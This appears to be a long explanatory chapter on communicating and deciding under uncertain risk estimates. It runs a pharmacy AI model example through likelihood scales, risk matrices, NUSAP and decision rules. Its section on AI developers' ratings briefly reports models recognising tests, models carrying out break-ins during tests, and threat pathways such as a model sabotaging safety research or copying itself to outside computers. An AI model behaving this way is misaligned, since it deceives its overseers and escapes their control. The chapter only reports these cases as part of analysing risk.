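| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 15% chance is "unlikely" in a climate report and "very unlikely" in an intelligence report. The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The Canadian climate assessment at changingclimate.ca uses the same terms, and its *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* describes their boundaries as "fuzzy".

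Neither scale suits rare disasters. The IPCC would call a severe error "exceptionally unlikely" whether it happened once in 200 answers or once in a billion, but the first rate would mean 250 severe errors a year at the pharmacy. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

The IPCC also rates the evidence separately from likelihood. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) bases confidence in a finding on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, which are not probabilities. An author can therefore have high confidence that something is about as likely as not, as with a fair coin. If a report gives a likelihood without a confidence level, the implied confidence is high or very high.

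People still confuse likelihood with confidence. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who had written IPCC reports. The experts gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the official range is the same. The American standard tries to prevent this confusion by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

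### How readers interpret the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as intended. In a 2009 experiment, 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought was intended. Their answers often fell outside the official ranges, even when they could see the IPCC's table.

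In a larger 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, readers everywhere took the terms to mean chances closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When they could consult the table, only about a quarter of their best estimates fell within the official range. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", raised this to about 40% and helped readers whatever their language.

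Bonnie Wintle and colleagues had better results with the American scale in a 2019 study of 924 participants. Interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time with no guidance and 66% of the time when the sentence included the range. A link to the table or a pop-up box made little difference. A developer that defines "low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to supply their own meaning.

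Safety claims may be especially easy to misread because they usually say that something is unlikely. In a reanalysis of the 2009 data, readers' estimates for "very unlikely" were further from the intended range, and varied more, than those for "very likely". Other experiments have found that people give the same word a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. The owner could avoid both problems by writing "5%" without the word.

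### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines a word for probability with a word for damage and gives each combination a grade. Companies like matrices because they fit on one page, and the EU's Code of Practice accepts them. Suppose the owner uses 10% a year as the boundary between "unlikely" and "possible", and counts damage between €10,000 and €100,000 as "moderate". Her matrix grades an unlikely, moderate loss as low risk and a possible, moderate loss as medium risk. She applies it to two hazards:

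| Hazard | Chance in a year | Damage | Grade | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant goes offline during a flu outbreak | 11% | €11,000 | Medium | €1,210 |
| A customer sues over a wrong dose | 9% | €90,000 | Low | €8,100 |

The lawsuit gets the lower grade, although its expected loss is nearly seven times as large. Someone who followed the grades would spend money on a backup connection first.

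Changing the boundaries would not prevent such reversals. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that they follow from sorting risks into bands. A hazard just below the 10% boundary with damage near €100,000 has an expected loss of almost €10,000. A hazard just above it with damage of €10,000 has an expected loss of about €1,000, but gets the higher grade. The same argument works at any boundary between two grades, as long as the bands have some width. Narrower bands make the errors smaller but don't remove them. Cox also showed that cells with the top and bottom grades can never share an edge if every top-grade risk is to be larger than every bottom-grade risk. A matrix therefore needs a middle grade, and reversals can still happen between that grade and the ones above and below it.

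Risk matrices perform worst when the more probable hazards do less damage, which is common. Suppose chance and damage each run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. Hazards with both values below 0.5 get "low", and their expected losses (chance times damage) are all above 0.125. The rest get "medium" because one value is above 0.5, but their expected losses are all below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every medium risk above every low one when the reverse is correct, which is worse than ranking them at random.

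Few people would rank the owner's lawsuit below the outage, because it is almost as probable and does eight times the damage. That holds even if expected loss isn't the only thing that matters, as Kaplan and Garrick would accept. A matrix can still help staff start a discussion, as long as they keep the figures behind each grade.

### Strength of knowledge

A matrix also treats a guess and a measurement alike. The risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009 that analysts should rate the knowledge behind a probability as weak, moderate or strong. They ask about assumptions, data, agreement among experts and understanding of what is going on. Knowledge is weak if it fails badly on any of these, strong if it does well on all that are relevant, and otherwise moderate. Here is how the owner might rate her estimate of the overall rate of false answers:

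| Criterion | Knowledge is weak if | Before the pilot (1.2%) | After the pilot (2.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | They greatly simplify the situation | Answers about children are false as often as those about adults | The pilot's questions resemble those that parents will ask |
| Data | They are missing, unreliable or irrelevant | None on children | 100 graded answers about children |
| Agreement | Experts strongly disagree | Nobody has asked them | One pharmacist graded the answers, and nobody has disputed the grades |
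| Understanding | Nobody understands the process, or models predict it badly | No basis for predicting errors about children | Errors are still hard to predict, but a sampled rate doesn't require predicting them |
| Rating | | Weak | Moderate |

Someone who saw only the sample sizes might prefer the 1.2%, which came from a much larger test. When the vendor replaces the model in March, the 2.6% will stay in her file, but its rating should fall to weak because the data will describe a different product. Her other estimate, 0.056 severe injuries a year, has weak support even after the pilot. The pharmacists' figures for the last step differed by a factor of 40.

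In later work Aven also asked whether anyone has checked for "unknown knowns", things that other people know but the analysts don't. The vendor's habit of replacing models was one of these, and asking the vendor what usually changes in a year would have revealed it. Even this check would miss a hazard that nobody knows about, so a strong rating doesn't mean that the list is complete.

Wilson and colleagues warn against treating the rating as a grade for the analyst's work. A careful study of a subject with little data will be rated "weak", but may still be better than one with plenty of data and undisclosed assumptions. Their review of research on AI hiring tools found that evaluators seldom report uncertainty. Only one of 21 common fairness metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

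Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a hiring process counts as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. In one of Wilson and colleagues' examples, a tool has an average ratio of 0.85, which looks acceptable, but greater variation around that average makes it over 60% more likely that the ratio will fall below 0.8. More data would help an evaluator estimate that variation, but wouldn't show whether 0.8 is the right limit. Wilson and colleagues point out that the limit comes from legal tradition, and that there is no evidence so far that it identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. They propose a report card that would show such gaps in the evidence beside the results, though nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers.

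### NUSAP

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, suggested in 1990 that the quality of a number should be part of how people write it. Their notation has five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree (NUSAP). The assessment is an overall judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree describes how people produced it, with scores from 0 to 4. For data, for example, experiments score 4, field data 3, calculated values 2, educated guesses 1 and uneducated guesses 0. The owner's two estimates might look like this:

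| Part | False answers | Severe injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 2.6 | 0.056 |
| Unit | % of answers that a pharmacist would grade false | Injuries a year from wrong answers about children |
| Spread | 1.7 to 4.0 | 0.006 to 0.22 |
| Assessment | Fair; the spread covers only chance variation in the pilot | Poor; the spread covers only the last step |
| Pedigree: data | 3 (field data) | 1 (educated guesses) |
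| Pedigree: theory | 1 (statistical processing) | 2 (computational model) |

Without the lower rows, the two numerals look equally reliable. Averaging the pedigree scores would give 2 for the first estimate and 1.5 for the second, which would hide that one rests on measurements and the other on guesses. The scores are also judgements, and a vendor grading its own data has a reason to grade it generously.

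### What AI developers mean by "low"

Anthropic publishes the most detailed risk ratings of any AI developer. In April 2026 it judged the overall risk from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing something its developer would object to) in its Mythos Preview model to be "very low", though higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised its rating to "low". Anthropic kept that rating in November for Claude Mythos 5.2.

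Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives no percentages for its main claims. It argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means at most 10%, as it does for the IPCC, the chance that such misalignment has gone unnoticed and people fail to prevent a catastrophe could be as high as 10% × 40%, or 4%. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.004%. The report's wording is compatible with both figures, and a thousandfold difference would matter to a regulator.

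The change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret. In a September system card, a document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic explained that the change reflected "our increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The IPCC would express greater uncertainty by lowering the confidence level and could leave the likelihood unchanged. Anthropic's rating combines the two, so a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the danger has grown or Anthropic has become less certain about it. Raising the rating may still have been right because, as Ord and colleagues showed, doubt about an analysis should raise the estimate of a risk that the analysis puts close to zero.

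The report describes its weaknesses in a section on limitations, which considers whether models might be better at hiding their behaviour, or at recognising tests, than Anthropic believes. But the rating didn't change as some of this evidence got weaker. As cheema notes, awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If the report had rated its evidence separately, this would have been a reason to lower that rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but describes how Anthropic turns test results into ratings as "a function of vibes". He adds that it usually leads to good decisions.

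The August report is more explicit than most about unlisted hazards. It names eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers, and separately rates the risk from any other pathway as low, on the grounds that careful threat modelling found no others worth adding. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers have prepared for the eight listed pathways, so success against those is poor evidence about a ninth. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice something unexpected, since it missed its models' three break-ins until it reviewed old test runs.

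*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) also describes how filters against bioweapon questions were switched off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict and acknowledged that finding this gap made similar undiscovered problems more probable. This was a sensible response to a surprise, and the ratio rule for awareness growth would not have produced it.

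Outsiders can check a threshold more easily if it has a number. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no such doubling. METR, an independent evaluator, later estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The numerical threshold makes clear what the two sides disagree about. By contrast, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,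 they had only the company's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not the underlying data.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly grade what a model can do, and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Their 2025 frameworks compare with Anthropic's 2026 ratings as follows:

| Developer | Main terms | Numerical meaning | Rating of the evidence | Unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
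| Anthropic | "Very low" or "low" risk | None for misalignment; a doubling for research speed | No separate grade; limitations described in words | Argues that other pathways carry low risk |
| OpenAI | "High" or "critical" capability | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; no probability | No separate grade | Keeps a second list of areas to research, and can add categories |
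| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | No probability of harm | No separate grade | Bases its levels on the main foreseeable routes to severe harm |

xAI's 2025 framework has numerical limits, but these are test scores. For example, it requires a model to lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty. That is a measurable condition, and a buyer still couldn't convert it into a chance of harm.

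SaferAI reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), gave them a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

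The review scored only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Companies have also revised their frameworks since the review. But a company that had adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was already avoidable.

### One judgement in four forms

The owner now has to write down the chance that the assistant contributes to at least one severe injury in its first year. Her 0.056 expected injuries correspond to a chance of about 5%, and the pharmacists' lowest and highest figures give 0.6% and 20%. She could put this in any of four ways:

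| Form | What she writes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "5%" | The disagreement among the pharmacists, and the fact that the figure covers only one route to injury |
| Range | "0.6% to 20%" | Which part of the range is more plausible, and the uncertainty in every step except the last |
| Word with a confidence rating | "Unlikely (0–33%), low confidence" | Most of the detail; the same words would fit a chance of 1% or 30% |
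| Conditional statement | "About 5%, if the model stays the same and the only danger is a parent following a wrong dose for a child. I have not considered adults, delayed treatment or a change of model." | An overall figure for the year, and any omission that she hasn't noticed |

The single number is the easiest to use in a calculation and to score afterwards. With the range, she would have to choose a value before working out an expected cost, and a reader might take 20% as a firm upper limit. If she used a word, it would have to be the broad term "unlikely", because the pharmacists' highest figure falls outside the IPCC's range for "very unlikely".

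Readers learn about the missing hazards only from the conditional statement. She can add the range and "weak knowledge" to it, though this makes the sentence longer. It is also the easiest form to distort when repeated, because a colleague who quotes only "about 5%" turns it back into the first form. When the vendor changes the model in March, anyone who has kept the whole sentence will see that its first condition no longer holds.

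## Making a decision with an incomplete estimate

However the owner words her estimate, she still has to decide whether to buy the assistant. Suppose that a false answer costs €200 on average, counting everything from wasted trips to the rare severe injury, and that the service is worth €300,000 a year before those costs. With 50,000 questions, it breaks even at a false-answer rate of 300,000 ÷ (50,000 × 200), or 3%. Her pilot gave these figures:

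| Overall rate | False answers a year | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (bottom of the range) | 830 | Gain of €134,000 |
| 2.56% (best estimate) | 1,280 | Gain of €44,000 |
| 4.0% (top of the range) | 2,000 | Loss of €100,000 |

If she had only the best estimate, she would buy. The range includes both gains and losses, so she needs a rule for choosing.

### Four rules for a range

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Here the gain is linear in the false-answer rate, so she can use the average rate of 2.56%. Buying has an expected gain of €44,000 and not buying gives zero, so she buys. The usual defence is that gains and losses even out over many independent decisions. That defence would be weak for a chain of 100 similar pharmacies, because they would share the same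 unknown false-answer rate and, if it were high, would all lose money.

The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected result of each option. Buying could lose €100,000, so she doesn't buy. This makes sense if such a loss would close the pharmacy. The rule also fits a common pattern of choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". No single probability for yellow supports both preferences, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Someone who judges each bet by the worst possible mix of balls for that bet would have both preferences.

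The weakness of the worst-case rule is that the decision depends entirely on the worst end of the range. Before the pilot, the top of the owner's range was 21%, which would have meant a loss of about €1.8 million. Under this rule, knowing very little about a product is nearly always a reason to reject it.

A weighted rule combines the worst and best cases. If she gives the worst case a weight of w and the best case a weight of 1 − w, buying scores €134,000 − €234,000 × w, so she buys if w is below 57%. Equal weights give a gain of €17,000. A higher w makes the rule more cautious, but the evidence doesn't determine the weight. Regulators face a similar choice. Gasiola and colleagues note that an assessor can use the upper limit on a harm's probability to be cautious, or the lower limit to avoid unnecessary regulation.

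The last rule, called E-admissibility, keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. Buying is best if the rate is below 3% and not buying is best if it is above 3%, so the rule keeps both. Jon Williamson objects that ranges lead to paralysis in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one purpose of ranges is to represent options that a person can't rank. E-admissibility reflects the evidence better than the other rules, but the owner still has to choose on some other ground.

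With more options, the rules can disagree in stranger ways. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. These are four of them:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
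| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Expected value favours bet 2 if the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and 67%, and bet 1 if it is higher. E-admissibility keeps these three. The worst-case rule chooses bet 5, although some other bet has a higher expected payment at every possible chance of heads. Bet 5's advantage is that its payment is certain. The two rules disagree only because the chance of heads is given as a range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules agree with expected value once the range shrinks to a single probability.

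### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would never have a range at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80%. She hears in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

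Suppose bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability would turn down A only if she put rain at 60% or more, and B only if she put it at 40% or less, so she would never turn down both. But if her estimate is a range from below 40% to above 60%, each bet has an expected gain at one end of the range and an expected loss at the other. E-admissibility, a rule that permits any choice that is best under some probability in the range, lets her refuse A and then refuse B, which gives up a certain $5. An official who bases one policy on the top of a range and the next on the bottom can lose in a similar way.

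Elga considers several ways the bettor could avoid this. She could evaluate bets at the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she might as well have a probability of 45%. Her range could narrow whenever she acts on it, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could also adopt a rule against refusing both bets in sequence. Elga objects that if she cares only about money, her choice about bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered her bet A, so rationality should require the same of her in both cases.

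Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that the argument doesn't cover every rule. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead can see that if she takes A, she will also want B, because the pair guarantees $5. If she would refuse B after refusing A, then refusing A would leave her with nothing, so she takes A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point but adds that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

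Suppose a ticket costs €4 and pays €10 if White's painted coin lands heads. Before you look at the coin, your probability for heads is 50%, so the ticket has an expected gain of €1. Once you see which side landed up, your range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. If you decide by the worst case, a loss of €4, you then refuse the ticket. You know beforehand that this will happen whichever side you see, so you should be willing to pay up to €1 not to look.

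Bradley and Steele (2014) defend ranges more generally in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. The best practical response is probably to judge related decisions together. Anyone who compares taking both bets with refusing both will see that taking both guarantees $5, whether or not they use a range.

### Robust decision making

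These rules all choose from a fixed list of options. Robust decision making (RDM), a method from the RAND Corporation, also tries to improve the list. It has roots in an argument at RAND in 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that the simulations were for insight, which made the sceptics wonder what such insight was worth. RDM's answer is to use models to find the weaknesses of a plan. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains, the analysis runs backward from a proposed decision:

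1. The people deciding set out their goals, options and uncertainties.
2. A computer works out how each plan performs in many plausible futures.
3. Analysts look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. They use this to improve the plan, then test it again.

Suppose the vendor also offers a version that answers only questions about adults, worth four-fifths as much, or €240,000 a year. The owner could try the plans in five futures by hand (results in thousands of euros a year):

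| Future | All questions | Adults only | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as in the test and pilot | 44 | 144 | 0 |
| Children's rate at the top of its range | −100 | 144 | 0 |
| New model equally good with children and adults (1.2%) | 180 | 144 | 0 |
| New model with twice the errors for everyone | −212 | 48 | 0 |
| New model with four times the errors | −724 | −144 | 0 |

The adults-only version is best in three rows and is never more than €144,000 behind the best plan. Not buying can be €180,000 behind, and buying the full service can be €724,000 behind. The owner could learn this without putting a probability on any row. Using the four rules, she compared two options when a third was better than both at every rate in her range.

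*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions when experts are sure to be surprised can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Someone still has to choose which futures to include in the table. If the owner added a row with ten times the errors, the adults-only version could be €720,000 behind, and not buying would look safest. Leaving that row out amounts to judging it too improbable to matter. The table also can't include a future that nobody has thought of.

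### Staged release and the value of another pilot

The adults-only plan loses money only if the rate of false answers for adults rises above 3%, so the owner can choose to stop if it does. Each month, a pharmacist grades a random sample of 300 answers, and the owner switches the assistant off if ten or more are false. If the rate is still 1.2%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4% a month. If a new model has quadrupled the rate to 4.8%, there is a 91% chance that the first month's sample will lead her to switch it off. By then she will have lost about €12,000, compared with €144,000 over a full year.

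She can also release the assistant in stages. For children's questions, it could start by drafting answers that a pharmacist checks before parents see them. If the drafts are good enough for several months, she could let parents see answers about common medicines directly. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a comparable policy in simulation. The policy gave an AI system less authority when its behaviour deteriorated and more when the evidence about it improved. However, the scenarios were artificial, and the researchers knew the system's true condition, which the owner would have to infer from her samples.

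Staged release works best for harms that are frequent, visible and limited. A sample of 300 answers will usually miss a fatal error that occurs once in 50,000. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The first clear sign of a catastrophe may come too late to prevent it.

Another pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change her decision. Suppose the vendor sells only the full service, which breaks even if the rate for children is 10.2%. Suppose also that her opinion about that rate is a Beta(8, 92) distribution, which has a mean of 8% and gives a 20% chance that the true rate is above 10.2%. Learning the exact rate would then be worth about €7,500 to her on average, and grading another 400 answers roughly €5,700. The grading would cost €2,000 at €5 an answer, so she should do it.

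If she can buy the adults-only version, the same pilot is worth almost nothing. Answering children's questions would then have to be worthwhile on its own, which requires a rate below 3%, and a rate that low has only about a 1% chance under her distribution.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Developers and regulators often set limits before they see an estimate, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit the product. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable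 below 1 in a million. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as helping a novice build a weapon, that requires extra safeguards if an AI model has it.

Risk thresholds address what people care about. Koessler and colleagues argue that they can also help a company spend its safety budget consistently and avoid committing too early to particular safeguards. But risk thresholds depend on risk estimates, which are unreliable for AI, and they give a company an incentive to produce low ones. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for which benefits. Capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate, but a capability threshold alone doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

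Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the latter for decisions. The owner could do something similar with a test result in place of a capability:

1. She decides to accept at most 0.02 severe injuries to children a year.
2. In the version of her tree that allows for busy hours, 16 dangerous answers led to 0.056 injuries, or 0.0035 each.
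3. Her limit therefore allows about 5.7 dangerous answers in 10,000 questions about children.
4. By the rule of three, the vendor needs about 5,250 answers about children with no dangerous ones to support that claim.

The vendor can run this test without knowing anything about her tree. But if the chance of injury at the last step is ten times higher than she assumed, the test should be ten times larger. For this sort of reason, Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform a threshold but not determine it.

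At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that companies' thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

### Severity in California and EU law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, puts numbers on severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

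- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 gives no probability above which a risk becomes "material", so two developers could agree that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance and disagree about whether it counts. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers only the hazards it lists, which excludes a disaster that kills 1,000 people by some other route. A developer could therefore correctly report a low catastrophic risk under the law while the overall risk of disaster was high.

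The EU's AI Act doesn't say how to combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Multiplying them can make a terrible but very improbable harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first identifies the uses that could do grave harm and then considers how probable that harm is. A regulator that started with probability might rule out rare but grave harms before considering their severity.

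The EU AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places. The ban has exceptions, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the systems cause harm. For uses on the Act's high-risk list, a low probability of harm can matter later, when a provider argues that its particular system poses no significant risk. This is an interpretation, and the Act's rules also depend on purposes and costs. For example, the Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

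Ranking harms by severity first helps when probability estimates are poor. The owner can tell that a wrong dose for an infant is worse than wrong advice about taking a tablet with food, even if she has no error rate for either. So she would spend her testing budget on infant doses first. The ranking still leaves out any harm she has not thought of.

### What an incomplete sum can show

When a decision depends on a threshold, hazards missing from a scenario sum also matter more for accepting a system than for rejecting it. The owner's three listed hazards gave a 4.5% chance of a severe injury in the first year, which is a lower bound if the figures are right. If her limit is 3%, she can reject the assistant without knowing about any other hazard. If her limit is 6%, she needs evidence that the unlisted hazards add less than 1.5 percentage points before she can accept it, and the sum doesn't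 provide that evidence.

An incomplete sum can therefore show that a risk is too high, but can't by itself show that it is low enough. That requires evidence about severe injuries from any cause, listed or not. If 300 similar pharmacies had each used the assistant for a year without a severe injury, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1% a year, provided that staff would have noticed an injury, the pharmacies' results were independent and the model stayed the same. This limit would cover unlisted causes because the record would include injuries from any cause. Developers have no such record for catastrophes, so a claim of low risk needs other support where unlisted causes are concerned, such as a safeguard that works against many causes.

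### Precaution and its costs

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this with how institutions treat errors. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Missing a real threat to humanity would be far worse than investigating a false one, so Price thinks those who dismiss the danger from AI bear the heavier burden of proof.

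Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI that could threaten the human species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

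That limit is hard to use. A flight is a repeated event with a clear beginning and end, and it isn't obvious whether the equivalent for AI is a model, a year or the whole future of the technology. No test could show that a new kind of system meets the limit, so requiring it for release would block every system whose developer couldn't rule out such a disaster by other means. Price acknowledges a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, could justify forbidding almost anything. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny, which is true, but as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, those probabilities are poorly supported.

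The bar should also depend on what the precaution costs. In simple terms, a precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking if

probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ damage it would prevent

For a disaster that would do €1 trillion in damage, a €1 million inspection is worthwhile if the probability is above one in a million. A ban that costs €100 billion in lost medicines and other benefits is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. Someone can therefore accept Price's principle as a reason to investigate AI risks and still oppose a ban. The case for precaution is stronger if the damage would be irreversible and the precaution could later be lifted.

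Refusing a technology can also cause harm that doesn't appear in the risk estimate. If the pharmacy turns down the assistant, its customers may take their questions to a general chatbot. If that chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, the same 50,000 questions will produce 2,500 false answers a year instead of 1,280, and no pharmacist will check a sample of its answers.
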